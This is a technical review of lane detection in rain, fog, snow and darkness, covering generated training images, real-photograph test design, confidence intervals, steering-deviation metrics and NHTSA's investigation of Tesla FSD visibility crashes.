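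Changing only the weather may not add enough variety. *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks* concludes that generating new images from existing layouts does not help, but inserting new objects does. Adding 420 samples with inserted objects, about 1.5% of the real total, raised the detector's score from 34.5 to 36.1. That conclusion may not apply to rare weather, where the real images lack variety in how the road looks. Ren and colleagues' generated clips reused the layouts of the real training clips and still improved lane detection in rain and fog.

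There is less evidence about how severe the generated weather should be. Rothmeier and colleagues overlaid snowflakes, raindrops and rain streaks at five strengths and found little effect on accuracy. They suspect that the effects were too weak or that the test images contained too little of such weather. A range of strengths is safer than one fixed setting, and Nie and colleagues' foggy training set includes each photograph at three fog densities. The range should run from barely noticeable weather to the heaviest in which two annotators still agree on the lane positions, and it should include the conditions in between. The simulated night scenes of Shapiro and colleagues, for example, leave out dusk because the sun is always at least 45 degrees below the horizon.

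### Generating more images or collecting real ones

Ren and colleagues compared the benefits of adding generated and real clips, although for path prediction rather than lane detection. They trained a model to predict the car's path over the next five seconds and measured the average distance between the predicted and actual paths. With 30,000 real clips, the error was 1.307. Adding 90,000 generated clips reduced it to 1.183, almost exactly the 1.182 achieved with 50,000 real clips. In this case, 4.5 generated clips reduced the error about as much as one additional real clip.

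The first generated clips helped most, with 15,000 producing about two thirds of the improvement that 90,000 did. Ren and colleagues also list three ways to reach the same accuracy: 60,000 real clips alone, 50,000 real and 25,000 generated (R = 0.5), or 39,000 real and 117,000 generated (R = 3). The second option replaces 10,000 real clips with 25,000 generated ones. The third replaces another 11,000 but needs 92,000 more generated clips, or more than eight for each real clip replaced. They give the target error as 1.35, but even their smallest real dataset had a lower error than that, and their other results suggest the target should be about 1.15.

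Adding more real data can also improve a model much more than adding generated data. In a vehicle-detection test, adding generated clips to 2,000 real ones (R = 1) raised the fog score from 0.265 to 0.308. Training on 20,000 real clips alone gave 0.418.

The case for collecting real images is stronger for snow, rain and fog than for night driving. In the pixel-labelling test by Shapiro and colleagues, generated images gave 62% of the improvement that real photographs gave at night, but only 16% in snow, 9% in rain and none in fog. The real training photographs came from the same dataset as the test photographs, which probably increased their advantage. Still, the results suggest spending an annotation budget on snow and heavy rain before night, particularly if the dataset already includes many night images, as CULane does.

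Collecting images does not always require new drives, because a company may already have thousands of hours of unlabelled recordings. The main work is then finding and annotating the right frames. Ren and colleagues found 1,000 unlabelled clips of sharp left turns or of pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, kept 400 for testing and generated about 3,000 clips from the rest. The generated clips made up at most 2% of the training set, but they reduced the path error from 0.774 to 0.692 around vulnerable road users and from 1.269 to 1.186 in left turns. The error on ordinary driving hardly changed.

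### A procedure for choosing the mix

1. **Reserve real images of the target weather** for validation and testing, and keep all frames from one drive together. If there are none, collect and label some before generating anything, because generated validation images share the generator's flaws.

2. **Train on real images alone** until more epochs stop helping, and repeat the run with different random seeds. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of 0.3 × √(2/5), or about 0.19. A gain below roughly 0.4 points could then easily be chance.

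3. **Add pixel effects**, such as darkening or fog by formula. This version is the one that the generated images have to beat. Every version should process the same number of images in training.

4. **Replace the pixel effects with generated images**, starting with one for every two real images. Try a quarter and double that amount, and choose the smallest ratio whose validation score is within chance variation of the best.

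5. **Check each condition separately**, along with clear weather and roads without lane lines. If false lanes increase, as they did at CULane's crossroads, look for labels on lines that are no longer visible. Mask those stretches or use milder weather, then train again.

6. **Measure what more real images would add** by training once with half of the labelled bad-weather images and once with all of them. Suppose going from 500 to 1,000 real snow images adds two points, while 10,000 generated ones add half a point. The next part of the budget should then go to labelling real snow.

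## Testing on real bad-weather images

Generated test images share the generator's flaws, so a detector trained on fog or snow from the same generator has an advantage it will not have in real weather. The FoggyCULane and HG-Lane papers also tested their detectors on real photographs, where the gains in fog, snow and rain were smaller than on generated images.

### Generated fog and real fog

Nie and colleagues trained SCNN on CULane alone and on CULane plus 49,596 images with fog added by formula. They tested both versions on generated fog and on VIL-100's 300 hazy frames, which show three real scenes. They also added fog to clear VIL-100 images, so that dataset has both real and generated fog. The table gives F1@50.

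| Test images | Trained on CULane | Trained on CULane plus fog | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CULane, light generated fog | 74.65 | 86.65 | 12.00 |
| CULane, medium generated fog | 51.41 | 81.53 | 30.12 |
| CULane, heavy generated fog | 11.09 | 70.41 | 59.32 |
| VIL-100, light generated fog | 62.81 | 73.25 | 10.44 |
| VIL-100, medium generated fog | 50.03 | 69.89 | 19.86 |
| VIL-100, heavy generated fog | 10.42 | 55.14 | 44.72 |
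| VIL-100, real fog, scene 1 | 59.13 | 66.82 | 7.69 |
| VIL-100, real fog, scene 2 | 57.01 | 59.44 | 2.43 |
| VIL-100, real fog, scene 3 | 40.15 | 46.08 | 5.93 |
| VIL-100, normal scenes | 78.94 | 82.03 | 3.09 |

The paper's main result is the rise from 11.09 to 70.41. Its text once gives the second figure as 89.21, which is the original detector's score on clear images. Most of VIL-100's real fog is thin, so heavy generated fog is the wrong comparison. Light and medium generated fog on VIL-100 were about as hard for the original detector as the first two real scenes. Training on fog added 10 points in light generated fog and 20 in medium, but an average of only 5.4 in real fog.

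Some of the 5.4-point gain may have little to do with fog. The same training also raised the score on normal VIL-100 scenes by 3.1 points. Both versions trained for five epochs, so the one given fog images processed 56% more images overall, and this extra training may have improved detection in all weather.

Nie and colleagues repeated the experiment with SCNN trained on VIL-100 instead of CULane. The score in heavy generated fog rose from 13.57 to 66.19, and scores in the three real scenes rose by 7.43, 1.87 and 5.85 points. Scores therefore improved with both training datasets, although both experiments used the same three real scenes. Four other detectors also improved greatly in generated fog, but Nie and colleagues tested only SCNN in real fog.

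The paper recommends training on a mixture of fog densities. In heavy generated fog, SCNN scored 65.91 after training on heavy fog alone and 70.41 after training on all three densities. The mixture added 1.5 points in medium fog and almost nothing in light fog. However, the mixed set also contained three times as many foggy images, so the experiment cannot show whether the gains came from variety or quantity. A fairer mixture would have used about 5,500 images of each density. Including some fog in training seems to matter more than matching its density exactly, since training on light fog alone raised the heavy-fog score from 11.09 to 60.33.

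### Counting detections without labels

VIL-100's fog was too thin to be a demanding test, so Nie and colleagues also downloaded 182 photographs of thicker fog, which had no lane labels. They counted every detected line as a false positive, as CULane's scoring does at crossroads, but treated a higher count as better. The count rose from 33 to 118, which they describe as detecting lanes in 64.84% of the images, up from 18.13%.

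The count includes every line the detector drew, whether or not it matched a real lane. A detector that drew the same line on every photograph would score 182, higher than both versions. The percentages are also accurate only if each detected line came from a different image. If the detector drew four lines at a time, 118 lines would come from only 30 images.

Some of the detected lines may be false, since training on mixed fog raised the number of false lines in CULane's crossroad images from 2,704 to 3,004. Labelling the 182 photographs would have shown whether they were, and would probably have taken a day or two.

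### HG-Lane on real photographs

Zhao and colleagues collected and labeled 200 real photographs each of snow, rain, fog, night and dusk. They tested CLRNet on these photographs, once after training it on HG-Lane's images and once after training it on the same amount of original CULane data.

HG-Lane's published gains on generated images are over a baseline that had only 4,000 normal images for training and validation, while the HG-Lane version had 24,000 images. The paper also includes a baseline trained on 24,000 normal images, which is the fairer comparison. The table shows the gain over each baseline on generated images, then the results on real photographs. The scores are F1@50 except in the last row.

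| Condition | Generated: gain over 4,000 normal images | Generated: gain over 24,000 normal images | Real: CULane training → HG-Lane training | Real: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 38.80 | 33.09 | 35.41 → 55.65 | 20.24 |
| Rain | 14.96 | 13.82 | 74.78 → 77.58 | 2.80 |
| Fog | 26.84 | 27.07 | 50.00 → 65.57 | 15.57 |
| Night | 21.50 | 28.92 | 22.47 → 60.02 | 37.55 |
| Dusk | 12.04 | 16.37 | 20.77 → 69.31 | 48.54 |
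| All images | 19.75 | 19.60 | 53.03 → 68.54 | 15.51 |
| All images, F1@75 | 26.40 | 21.92 | 21.62 → 27.48 | 5.86 |

The smaller baseline makes HG-Lane's gains look larger in some conditions. Against the larger baseline, the published rise in generated snow, from 46.08 to 84.88, shrinks by almost six points. The gain on normal images halves, from 8.63 to 4.36, and the gain in mF1 falls from 20.87 to 17.61. At night and dusk, HG-Lane's gains are greater against the larger baseline, because the additional daylight images had made CLRNet worse in the dark.

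On real photographs, the gains in snow and fog are still large, but the score in rain rose by only 2.8 points, a fifth of the gain on generated rain. CLRNet already scored 74.78 in the real rain, so these photographs may show mild weather. HG-Lane's generated rain may also lack the reflections and spray that make lanes harder to detect on real roads.

The results are uneven, which the overall gain of 15.51 points doesn't show. The unweighted average of the five gains is 24.9 points. The overall score pools all the lane lines, so conditions with more lines per image count for more, and the rain photographs probably contained the most lines.

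### Did the baseline train on night images?

The gains at night and dusk need another explanation, because they are larger on real photographs than on generated ones. The baseline may have trained on no night images. The baselines for the generated test used only normal images. For the real test, Zhao and colleagues say only that the baseline used the "same amount of original CULane data", which could mean only normal images or a random sample. About 14% of CULane's training images show night, so a random sample of 24,000 would include roughly 3,400 night images.

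The baseline's score of 22.47 is very low compared with results on CULane's own night images. *[Re] CLRNet* (2023) reports that the same size of CLRNet, trained on all of CULane, scored 75.11 on those images in the original paper and 73.72 in the replication. Either the baseline trained on few or no night images, or the 200 new photographs are much harder than CULane's. Differences between cameras could also contribute. The baseline also did worse at dusk than at night, which is odd because dusk was its best adverse condition on generated images.

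The evaluation doesn't include a CLRNet trained on all of CULane, including its night images, and tested on the same 200 photographs. Someone who already has CULane needs that comparison to see how much generated night images add to real ones. When Liu and colleagues measured this on CULane, the gain was about two points.

### Lines found but badly placed

After training on HG-Lane's images, CLRNet had an F1@75 of 72.79 on generated images but only 27.48 on real ones. Of the lines that matched at the looser F1@50 threshold, 82% also matched at the F1@75 threshold on generated images, compared with 40% on real ones. These shares are F1@75 divided by F1@50, which is valid because both scores use the same predictions and labels.

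The test photographs are a more likely cause than HG-Lane moving the lane lines in its training images, because the baseline, which trained on unaltered photographs, had almost the same share on the real images (41%). The test photographs may come from different cameras or be labelled slightly differently. Training on generated images helped CLRNet find more lines but not place them more accurately.

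Two annotators could narrow this down by labelling the same photographs independently. Scoring one person's lines against the other's would show how high F1@75 can reasonably go. If two careful people reach only 50, a detector's score of 27 is much closer to the achievable limit than if they reach 95.

### Scores that cannot all be right

Zhao and colleagues also trained other detectors on their benchmark, and some of the published scores contradict each other. LSTR, a curve-fitting detector, has category scores between 74.40 and 84.38 but an overall F1@50 of 65.07. If P is the number of predicted lines and L the number of labelled ones, then

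F1 = 2TP / (P + L)

Pooling the categories sums their numerators and denominators separately. The pooled score is therefore an average of the category scores, weighted by P + L, so it cannot be lower than the lowest category score.

LSTR's mF1 is impossible as well. F1 never rises as the IoU threshold gets stricter, so the scores at the five thresholds from 0.55 to 0.75 must each be at least as high as F1@75. Since mF1 averages ten thresholds, it must be at least

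(F1@50 + 5 × F1@75) / 10

For LSTR this gives 36.4, but the published figure is 16.48. The rows for SCNN, SAD and both versions of UFLD and RESA break the same rule by 1.5 to 3.1 points. CLRNet's scores pass both checks. These checks take a few minutes and are worth running before relying on any table of lane scores.

### Cleaning the image while driving

A driving system can try to remove the weather from each frame before detection, instead of training the detector on bad weather. Zhao and colleagues tested two such image-restoration methods each for rain, snow and fog on their real photographs. The table gives CLRNet's F1@50, with the added time per image on an RTX 3090 in brackets.

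| Weather | No cleaning | First method | Second method | HG-Lane training, no cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 74.78 | EfficientDeRain: 74.82 (4.8 ms) | NeRD-Rain: 74.86 (9.2 ms) | 77.58 |
| Snow | 35.41 | DeSnowNet: 35.21 (10.2 ms) | HDCW-Net: 37.21 (6.3 ms) | 55.65 |
| Fog | 50.00 | NLD: 51.58 (5.1 ms) | GFN: 53.20 (7.4 ms) | 65.57 |

Cleaning the images hardly helped. The largest gain was 3.2 points, in fog, and DeSnowNet made the snow score slightly worse. Zhao and colleagues observe that these methods remove some rain streaks, snowflakes and haze, but the images still look like bad weather. Removing falling snowflakes also leaves the snow on the road in the image.

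At 30 frames per second, a system has about 33 milliseconds to process each frame, and DeSnowNet would use almost a third of that even on a powerful desktop graphics card. Training on generated images adds no processing time while driving, because the extra computation happens beforehand.

The comparison has gaps, though. The cleaning methods tested date from 2016 (NLD) and 2018 (DeSnowNet and GFN), so newer ones might do better. Zhao and colleagues do not report retraining CLRNet on cleaned images, which would let it adapt to whatever the cleaning leaves behind. They also did not combine cleaning with HG-Lane training or test any method for brightening night images.

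### Real images can also make an easy test

A test on real fog images may still not be demanding. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Robust Real-Time Lane Detection Method with Fog-Enhanced Feature Fusion*, introduced FoggyLane, a set of 1,423 labelled images of foggy roads. They photographed 1,086 on a few drives in Suzhou and Urumqi and took the other 337 from two YouTube videos. They divided the images so that the training, validation and test sets had similar proportions of each scene type, but do not say whether they kept all images from the same drive in one set.

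Detectors trained and tested on FoggyLane reached F1@50 scores between about 82 and 95. SCNN scored 84.01, compared with 71.6 on CULane. The higher score may be due to the FoggyLane test set containing frames recorded shortly before or after training frames, on the same road with the same traffic. Fog itself is unlikely to make lanes easier to find.

Putting separate drives in the training and test sets is not enough if the drives cover the same streets. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) examined datasets for online mapping, in which a network draws lane dividers and road edges from a car's sensor data. In nuScenes, about 86% of the test samples lay within five metres of a training sample. When the training and test sets covered separate areas, the mean average precision of some methods fell by more than 45 points.

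*Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026) found the same problem in NAVSIM, a benchmark for software that plans a car's path, where 89.6% of the test scenes lay within four metres of a training scene. The researchers made a new split with separate training and test areas, then compared models trained on each split, using 7,941 scenes that were in neither training set. Models that used cameras or other sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points higher when trained on the original split, while a model without sensors scored 1.5 points higher. For one planner, the difference was 6.9 points where a drive in the original training set had passed the same place in the same direction, and 0.7 elsewhere.

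That planner also drew a map of the road around the car. With the original split, its lane centre lines had an IoU of 0.324 where the road was visible and 0.354 where it was hidden from the sensors. It could only have drawn the hidden parts so well by remembering the streets. When the training and test sets covered separate areas, the IoU for hidden parts fell to 0.097.

A detector's memory of its training roads is especially misleading when snow hides the lane lines. A detector trained on a street in summer may place the buried lines correctly from the buildings alone, then fail on a street it hasn't seen. A high score on snow-covered roads is convincing only if the detector has never trained on those roads in any weather.

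Overlap can also come from almost identical images. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a check that uses perceptual hashing, which reduces each image to a short code so that similar images get similar codes. Hashing may not match a photograph with its snowy version, so each generated image should also include the file name of its source photograph.

### What 200 images can show

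A score from 200 photographs would change if someone photographed another 200. Suppose, for simplicity, that a detector either succeeds or fails on each image and succeeds on 65%. The standard error is

√(0.65 × 0.35 / 200) = 0.034

The 95% confidence interval is about ±6.6 points. Each image contains several lane lines, which adds some information, but a detector that fails on one line in an image tends to fail on the others too.

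When two detectors run on the same images, most of the variation in difficulty between images cancels out. Only images on which one detector succeeds and the other fails affect the comparison. If these make up a share q of n images, the standard error of the difference is at most √(q/n). The table gives the approximate 95% interval for the difference.

| Independent test images | Detectors differ on 10% | Detectors differ on 20% |
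|---|---|---|
| 200 | ±4.4 points | ±6.2 points |
| 500 | ±2.8 | ±3.9 |
| 1,000 | ±2.0 | ±2.8 |
| 2,000 | ±1.4 | ±2.0 |

By this measure, HG-Lane's 2.8-point gain in real rain could easily be due to chance, as could every gain from image cleaning. HG-Lane's gains in snow, fog and darkness are too large to be easily explained by chance, provided the 200 images are independent.

The images may not be independent. If 200 images come from ten drives, with 20 frames each, and results within a drive have a correlation of 0.3, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. The test is then about as informative as one with 30 independent images. If the detectors differ on 20% of the images, the confidence interval widens to ±16 points, enough to put even HG-Lane's fog gain in doubt. Zhao and colleagues do not say how many drives their photographs came from.

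The real-fog test on VIL-100 provides even weaker evidence because it covers only three scenes, and frames from one scene share the same road, camera and fog. If each scene counts as one observation, the average gain is 5.4 points, with a 95% interval from about −1.3 to 12.0. Results improved in all three scenes, which is encouraging, but more frames from the same scenes would add very little evidence.

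Chance variation in training adds to this. It is small across CULane's 34,680 test images, where *CLRerNet* reports a score of 80.86 ± 0.06 for one version of CLRNet trained repeatedly. Smaller categories can vary much more. The replication of the smallest CLRNet scored 0.7 points below the original overall but 3.9 points below it on shadows, a category with 936 images.

### Designing the test

Testing first requires real photographs of each target condition. For snow-covered roads, someone will probably have to collect them, since *SnowyLane* found none in the public lane datasets. Many short drives are better than a few long ones. Fifty drives with ten labelled frames each are far more informative than two drives with 250 each.

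The training data should contain no images of the test roads, including clear-weather photographs and generated images made from them. At least some of the test images should also come from a camera not used in training. If the detector will run on only one camera, results for the new camera's images should be reported separately, because a new camera can lower the score for reasons unrelated to weather.

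The test set should also include clear-weather images of the same roads, to measure how much the weather itself lowers the score. In *LanePerf* (Wu, Slieter and colleagues, 2025), CLRNet trained on clear-weather images from the OpenLane dataset had an F1 of 0.61 on real images in clear weather, 0.47 in rain and 0.63 in fog. Fog is unlikely to help a detector, so the foggy images probably show easier roads or only thin fog. Road type made a large difference in another test, where CLRNet trained on residential streets scored 0.60 on highways and 0.41 on urban roads.

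Each condition needs its own precision, recall, F1@50 and F1@75. It also helps to group snow images by how much of the lane paint is covered, and fog images by visibility. Otherwise, a gain in light snow can hide a loss on fully covered roads.

The evaluation should include images without lane lines, such as junctions, unmarked roads and car parks, in the same weather, and for these images it should report the number of false lines per 100 images instead of F1. This would show whether a detector has learned to draw a standard layout on any white or dark surface.

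A good way to compute the confidence interval is the bootstrap that Poh and colleagues used, which estimates how much a result would vary by repeatedly resampling the test data. For lane detection, the software draws whole drives at random, with replacement, until it has as many as the original test set. It adds up each detector's true positives, false positives and false negatives on those drives and computes the difference in F1. Both detectors must use the same drives in each repetition. After 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. With fewer than about 20 drives, the interval tends to be too narrow.

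The test should compare the three versions from the training procedure: real images alone, real images plus pixel effects, and real images plus generated ones. Nobody should use the test photographs to choose a random seed, a mixing ratio or a confidence threshold.

### Estimating F1 without labels

A fleet of cars records far more bad-weather footage than anyone can label. Wu and colleagues developed LanePerf to estimate a detector's F1 score on unlabelled footage. These estimates can help choose which footage to label, but they cannot replace a test on labelled images.

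The simplest existing method uses the average confidence score of all the detected lines as its estimate. If the detector finds no lines, the estimate is zero, even when the road has no lines.

LanePerf also uses the image itself. A pretrained CLIP network turns the image into features that reflect the weather, light and type of road. A second network processes CLRNet's internal features for each detected line and averages the results, so it can handle any number of lines. If CLRNet detects none, the network uses a learned substitute. A final network combines both sets of features and predicts an F1 score between 0 and 1. It learns this from labelled validation images of the same kind that CLRNet trained on, such as clear-weather images.

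Wu and colleagues tested the method on OpenLane clips of about 200 consecutive frames each, recorded in conditions absent from the training data. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 and the rank correlation, which is 1 if the method ranks the clips in exactly the right order of difficulty.

| Condition | LanePerf: error | Average confidence: error | LanePerf: rank correlation | Average confidence: rank correlation |
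|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.117 | 0.135 | 0.740 | 0.642 |
| Fog | 0.087 | 0.120 | 0.764 | 0.732 |
| Night | 0.113 | 0.098 | 0.807 | 0.793 |
| Dawn or dusk | 0.118 | 0.145 | 0.804 | 0.742 |
| All ten tests | 0.117 | 0.130 | 0.727 | 0.669 |

An error of 0.117 is nearly 12 points on the scale used for CULane, about four times HG-Lane's gain in real rain. Averaging over many clips would reduce random errors but would not correct a tendency to overestimate every snowy clip. These tests included no separate snow category.

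Comparing detectors before and after training on generated weather is harder still. LanePerf relies on one detector's internal features, so it needs refitting each time the detector is retrained. Training on labels for hidden lines can also make a detector more confident without making it more accurate, which could raise a performance estimate based on confidence.

The ranking is more useful than the estimated score. An engineer with 10,000 unlabelled winter clips could run LanePerf on all of them and have annotators label the lowest-ranked ones, where the detector is most likely to fail. Those clips over-represent failures, so the final test set for measuring the detector's average score should come from a random sample of drives, with results on the difficult clips reported separately.

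## Judging whether driving has become safer

A better F1 score leads to fewer crashes only if the car steers better with the improved detector, the system or the driver notices the remaining failures, and dangerous events become rarer on real roads. The tests of FoggyCULane and HG-Lane on real photographs covered only detection. Evidence about the later steps comes mostly from driving systems trained without generated weather.

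### Measuring how far the car strays

Sato and Chen proposed two measures that convert a detector's output into metres from the lane centre. End-to-end lateral deviation (E2E-LD) is the furthest a simulated car gets from the centre within a set time T:

E2E-LD = max |Lₜ − Cₜ|, for t ≤ T

L is the car's sideways position and C is the lane centre's position at the same point along the road. Sato and Chen set T to 20 frames, or one second. OpenPilot's controller steers by the detected lines, and a simple motion model gives the car's position in the next frame. The software then warps the recorded video to show the road from that position.

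Warping every frame takes a lot of computation. Per-frame simulated lateral deviation (PSLD) needs no new images, so engineers can compute it while a detector is training. The simulated car uses the detector's output for one frame only, then follows the true lane centre. The software divides the largest deviation over the next few frames by the number of frames. If one bad detection pushes the car 0.3 metres off centre within ten frames, PSLD is 0.03 metres.

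Sato and Chen tested four detectors trained on TuSimple on 100 one-second clips recorded at more than 30 mph. They then trained the detectors further on 100 other clips from the same collection and repeated the test. They also ran each test with a patch added to the road surface, designed to mislead the detector. The table gives the results before and after the further training. The F1 scores follow TuSimple's rules and are for the clips without a patch.

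| Detector | F1 | Deviation | Deviation with misleading patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 0.84 → 0.84 | 0.21 → 0.20 m | 0.48 → 0.52 m |
| UFLD | 0.81 → 0.84 | 0.18 → 0.18 m | 0.58 → 0.62 m |
| PolyLaneNet | 0.50 → 0.86 | 0.20 → 0.13 m | 0.38 → 0.54 m |
| LaneATT | 0.75 → 0.85 | 0.21 → 0.14 m | 0.72 → 0.71 m |

Before the further training, F1 was a poor predictor of which detector steered best. PolyLaneNet, a curve-fitting detector, had by far the lowest F1 but steered about as well as SCNN, which had the highest. Sato and Chen point out that a car can stay centred even when the detected lines are more than 20 pixels off, as long as they run parallel to the real ones.

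The further training is the part of this experiment most like adapting a detector to new weather, and its results are more encouraging. The two detectors whose F1 rose most also steered seven centimetres closer to the centre, while the other two hardly changed on either measure. After this training, the four detectors had almost the same F1, but their deviations still ranged from 0.13 to 0.20 metres.

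### The sign of the correlation

Sato and Chen also calculated the correlation between F1 and deviation for each detector. Without the patch, the correlations were between −0.55 and −0.60. They took this to mean that improving F1 may have made driving worse.

A negative correlation between F1 and deviation probably means the opposite, that the car strayed less where F1 was higher. Deviation is a distance, so a larger value is worse, and Sato and Chen don't mention reversing its sign. They also treat the positive correlation between PSLD and E2E-LD as agreement, which fits this reading because both measures rise as steering gets worse.

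On ordinary roads, F1 is a useful but limited guide to steering. Its correlation with deviation is −0.58, which leaves about two thirds of the variation unexplained. PSLD did no better for three of the four detectors, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.54.

With the misleading patch, F1 correlated only weakly with steering (−0.06 to −0.28), while PSLD's correlation was at least 0.93 for every detector. Tyre tracks and reflections also add false edges to the road, although unlike the patch they are not designed to fool a network. F1 may therefore be least informative in the conditions where bad-weather training matters most.

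The experiment has no separate results for rain, fog or snow, and one second is too short to reveal a slow drift. In the AAA spray test, each car had nearly half a minute in which it could leave its lane. Repeating the experiment in bad weather would require continuous video with the car's speed, steering angle and position. CULane has only separate frames, so new test drives would need to record those measurements along with the images.

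### Two detectors with the same F1

Suppose a car is in the middle lane of three, each 3.6 metres wide. The lane lines are 5.4 and 1.8 metres to its left, and 1.8 and 5.4 metres to its right. Detector A misses the line furthest to the left, and detector B misses the line just to the left of the car. Each finds three of the four lines and invents none, so both have the same score:

F1 = (2 × 3) / (2 × 3 + 0 + 1) = 0.86

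The planning software steers toward the midpoint between the nearest detected line on each side. With detector A, that is the true centre of the lane. Detector B misses the lane's left line, so the nearest line it detects on the left is 5.4 metres away. The target is then (−5.4 + 1.8) / 2 = −1.8 metres, which is the position of the missed line. Good planning software would reject a lane that had suddenly become 7.2 metres wide, but F1 does not measure whether a detector depends on this safeguard, as B does and A does not.

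Smaller errors can also affect steering without changing the score. Suppose detector C places the left line 8 pixels too far left and the right line 8 pixels too far right, while detector D places both 8 pixels too far left. All four errors are within the 10 pixels that F1@50 allows. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, 8 pixels is 16 centimetres on the road 20 metres away. Detector C's errors cancel out, but detector D moves the car's target 16 centimetres to the left. Training on images from a generator that shifts every road in the same direction would tend to produce a detector like D.

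### Driving through generated conditions

Baresi and colleagues tested whole driving systems by changing the images in a simulator as the car drove. The simulator draws a frame, a network changes the weather or scenery in it, the driving system computes a steering angle from the changed frame, and the simulator moves the car.

Diffusion models were too slow to use during test runs and could make consecutive frames look very different, so the researchers used diffusion images to train a separate CycleGAN for each combination of condition and editing method. A CycleGAN took only 12 milliseconds per frame, which lengthened a test run from 15.7 to 16.0 minutes.

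Testing four lane-keeping systems in nine conditions with three editing methods took 108 runs. The cars left the lane or hit something 600 times. Each figure in the table is the total number of failures for one condition and method, over 12 runs.

| Conditions | InstructPix2Pix | Inpainting | Inpainting, then ControlNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny, summer, afternoon | 35 | 12 | 22 |
| Autumn, desert, winter | 124 | 24 | 20 |
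| Dust storm, forest, night | 252 | 61 | 50 |
| Total | 411 | 97 | 92 |

The same systems failed 31 times in the simulator's own weather and lighting. Baresi and colleagues say their method found 20 times as many failures, but do not say how many runs the 31 failures came from, so the failure rate with their method may be less than 20 times as high.

The editing itself probably caused some of the 600 failures. More than two thirds occurred on images from InstructPix2Pix, which people rated as less realistic than those from the other two methods. Even the sunny, summer and afternoon images, which were closest to the training data, led to 69 failures. A failure in a generated dust storm is therefore a good reason to test the system in real dust, but the number of failures does not predict how often the system would fail there.

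The four systems also differ from a lane detector with a separate controller because they steer directly from the image and never output lane lines. These results are therefore stronger evidence about the test method than about lane detection.

Baresi and colleagues left out rain and snow because these reduce tyre grip as well as visibility. The highest speed at which a car can take a flat bend of radius R is √(μgR), where μ is the friction between tyre and road and g is the acceleration due to gravity. With a radius of 100 metres, the limit is about 63 mph on dry asphalt (μ = 0.8) and 31 mph on packed snow (μ = 0.2). If the images show snow but the simulator still uses dry-road friction, a car could pass the test at a speed that would send it off a real snowy bend.

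Baresi and colleagues retrained driving systems on a mixture of original and generated images, then tested them in the simulator's own conditions. Failures fell by 35.2% on average and by as much as 81.7% in fog. Because the test conditions did not come from the image generator, this is better evidence than a test on more generated images. However, the original systems had only 31 failures in those conditions, so the average improvement is about 11 fewer failures. The researchers also do not report a comparison with systems trained for just as long on the original images alone.

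In a more complex city simulation, InterFuser, a driving system that uses three cameras and lidar, ran 25 red lights and hit three vehicles in the generated conditions, but did neither in the original ones. The generated weather did not affect the lidar data, so real fog could be even harder for the system.

### Failures without a warning

Training can reduce a lane detector's errors but increase the number that occur without a warning to the driver. Suppose a detector fails badly on 100 foggy stretches of road, and the system warns the driver on 80 of them. After training on generated fog, the detector fails on only 60. But its confidence scores are also higher, and the system bases its warnings on those scores, so it now warns the driver on only 30 of the 60, and the number of failures without a warning rises from 20 to 30.

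This could easily happen when training images keep labels on hidden lane lines. The warning system therefore needs its own test after every retraining. For each serious error, the test should record whether the system warned the driver and how many seconds the driver had to react.

US regulators are investigating late and missing warnings in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a camera-only driver-assistance system that the driver must supervise. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) opened an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million vehicles, a step that can lead to a recall. The agency had identified nine crashes in conditions such as glare and airborne dust, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, FSD failed to detect that its cameras had a poor view, or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash.

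Tesla began developing an update to its visibility monitoring on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting, and it is examining six more incidents.

The investigation began in October 2024 with four crashes, according to the NHTSA summary that closed its first stage (2026). It was still open in October 2026, when Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described its scope.

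Better lane detection would probably not have prevented these crashes. In the additional crashes that NHTSA found in Tesla's responses, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The investigation is relevant because lane detection also depends on cameras, and drivers who use it also need to know when the cameras no longer show the road clearly enough.

In July 2026, NHTSA asked how long FSD takes to recognise poor visibility, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert the system switches off (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). It also asked why Tesla changed one alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime.

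The request defines reduced visibility as conditions the vehicle cannot clear. According to the request, wipers may clear ordinary rain and headlights may overcome darkness. This overestimates how much they help a lane detector, because wipers do not remove reflections from wet asphalt and headlights light distant paint only weakly.

### Speed, maps and other sensors

Slowing down gives any detector more time. Suppose fog leaves only 40 metres of road visible, the system or driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, and the car can brake at 4 metres per second squared on the wet surface. The highest speed v from which it can stop within that distance satisfies

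1.5v + v² / (2 × 4) = 40

This gives about 12.9 metres per second, or 29 mph. At 45 mph, the car would need about 81 metres. Better lane detection does not change this calculation unless the system can also detect obstacles further away.

A map can supply the position of lane lines buried under snow if the car's exact location is known. In the US winter track tests, the prototype with lidar and a map kept its lane in tyre ruts where the camera-based car could not. Lidar can also detect paint, which reflects laser light differently from asphalt, but only while the paint is exposed. Radar works well in fog and can detect vehicles, but ordinary automotive radar cannot detect painted lines.

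More sensors do not guarantee a better response. The German motoring club ADAC tested automatic braking in a hall that can simulate heavy rain, fog and low-sun glare. Kurier's *Tesla, BYD oder Mercedes* reports that the cars drove at 30 km/h towards stationary and moving obstacles, and that none passed every test.

| Car | Result |
|---|---|
| Mercedes CLA | Best overall, and stopped even in dense fog, but once began braking for a pedestrian and then stopped braking for no clear reason |
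| Nio EL6, with camera, radar and lidar | Satisfactory overall, but reacted too little or not at all when visibility was below 20 metres |
| Tesla, with cameras only | No problems in rain or light fog. In harder tests it detected the obstacle or gave a warning, but did not make an emergency stop |
| BYD Seal | Weak in nearly all conditions, with almost no reaction in heavy rain or dense fog |

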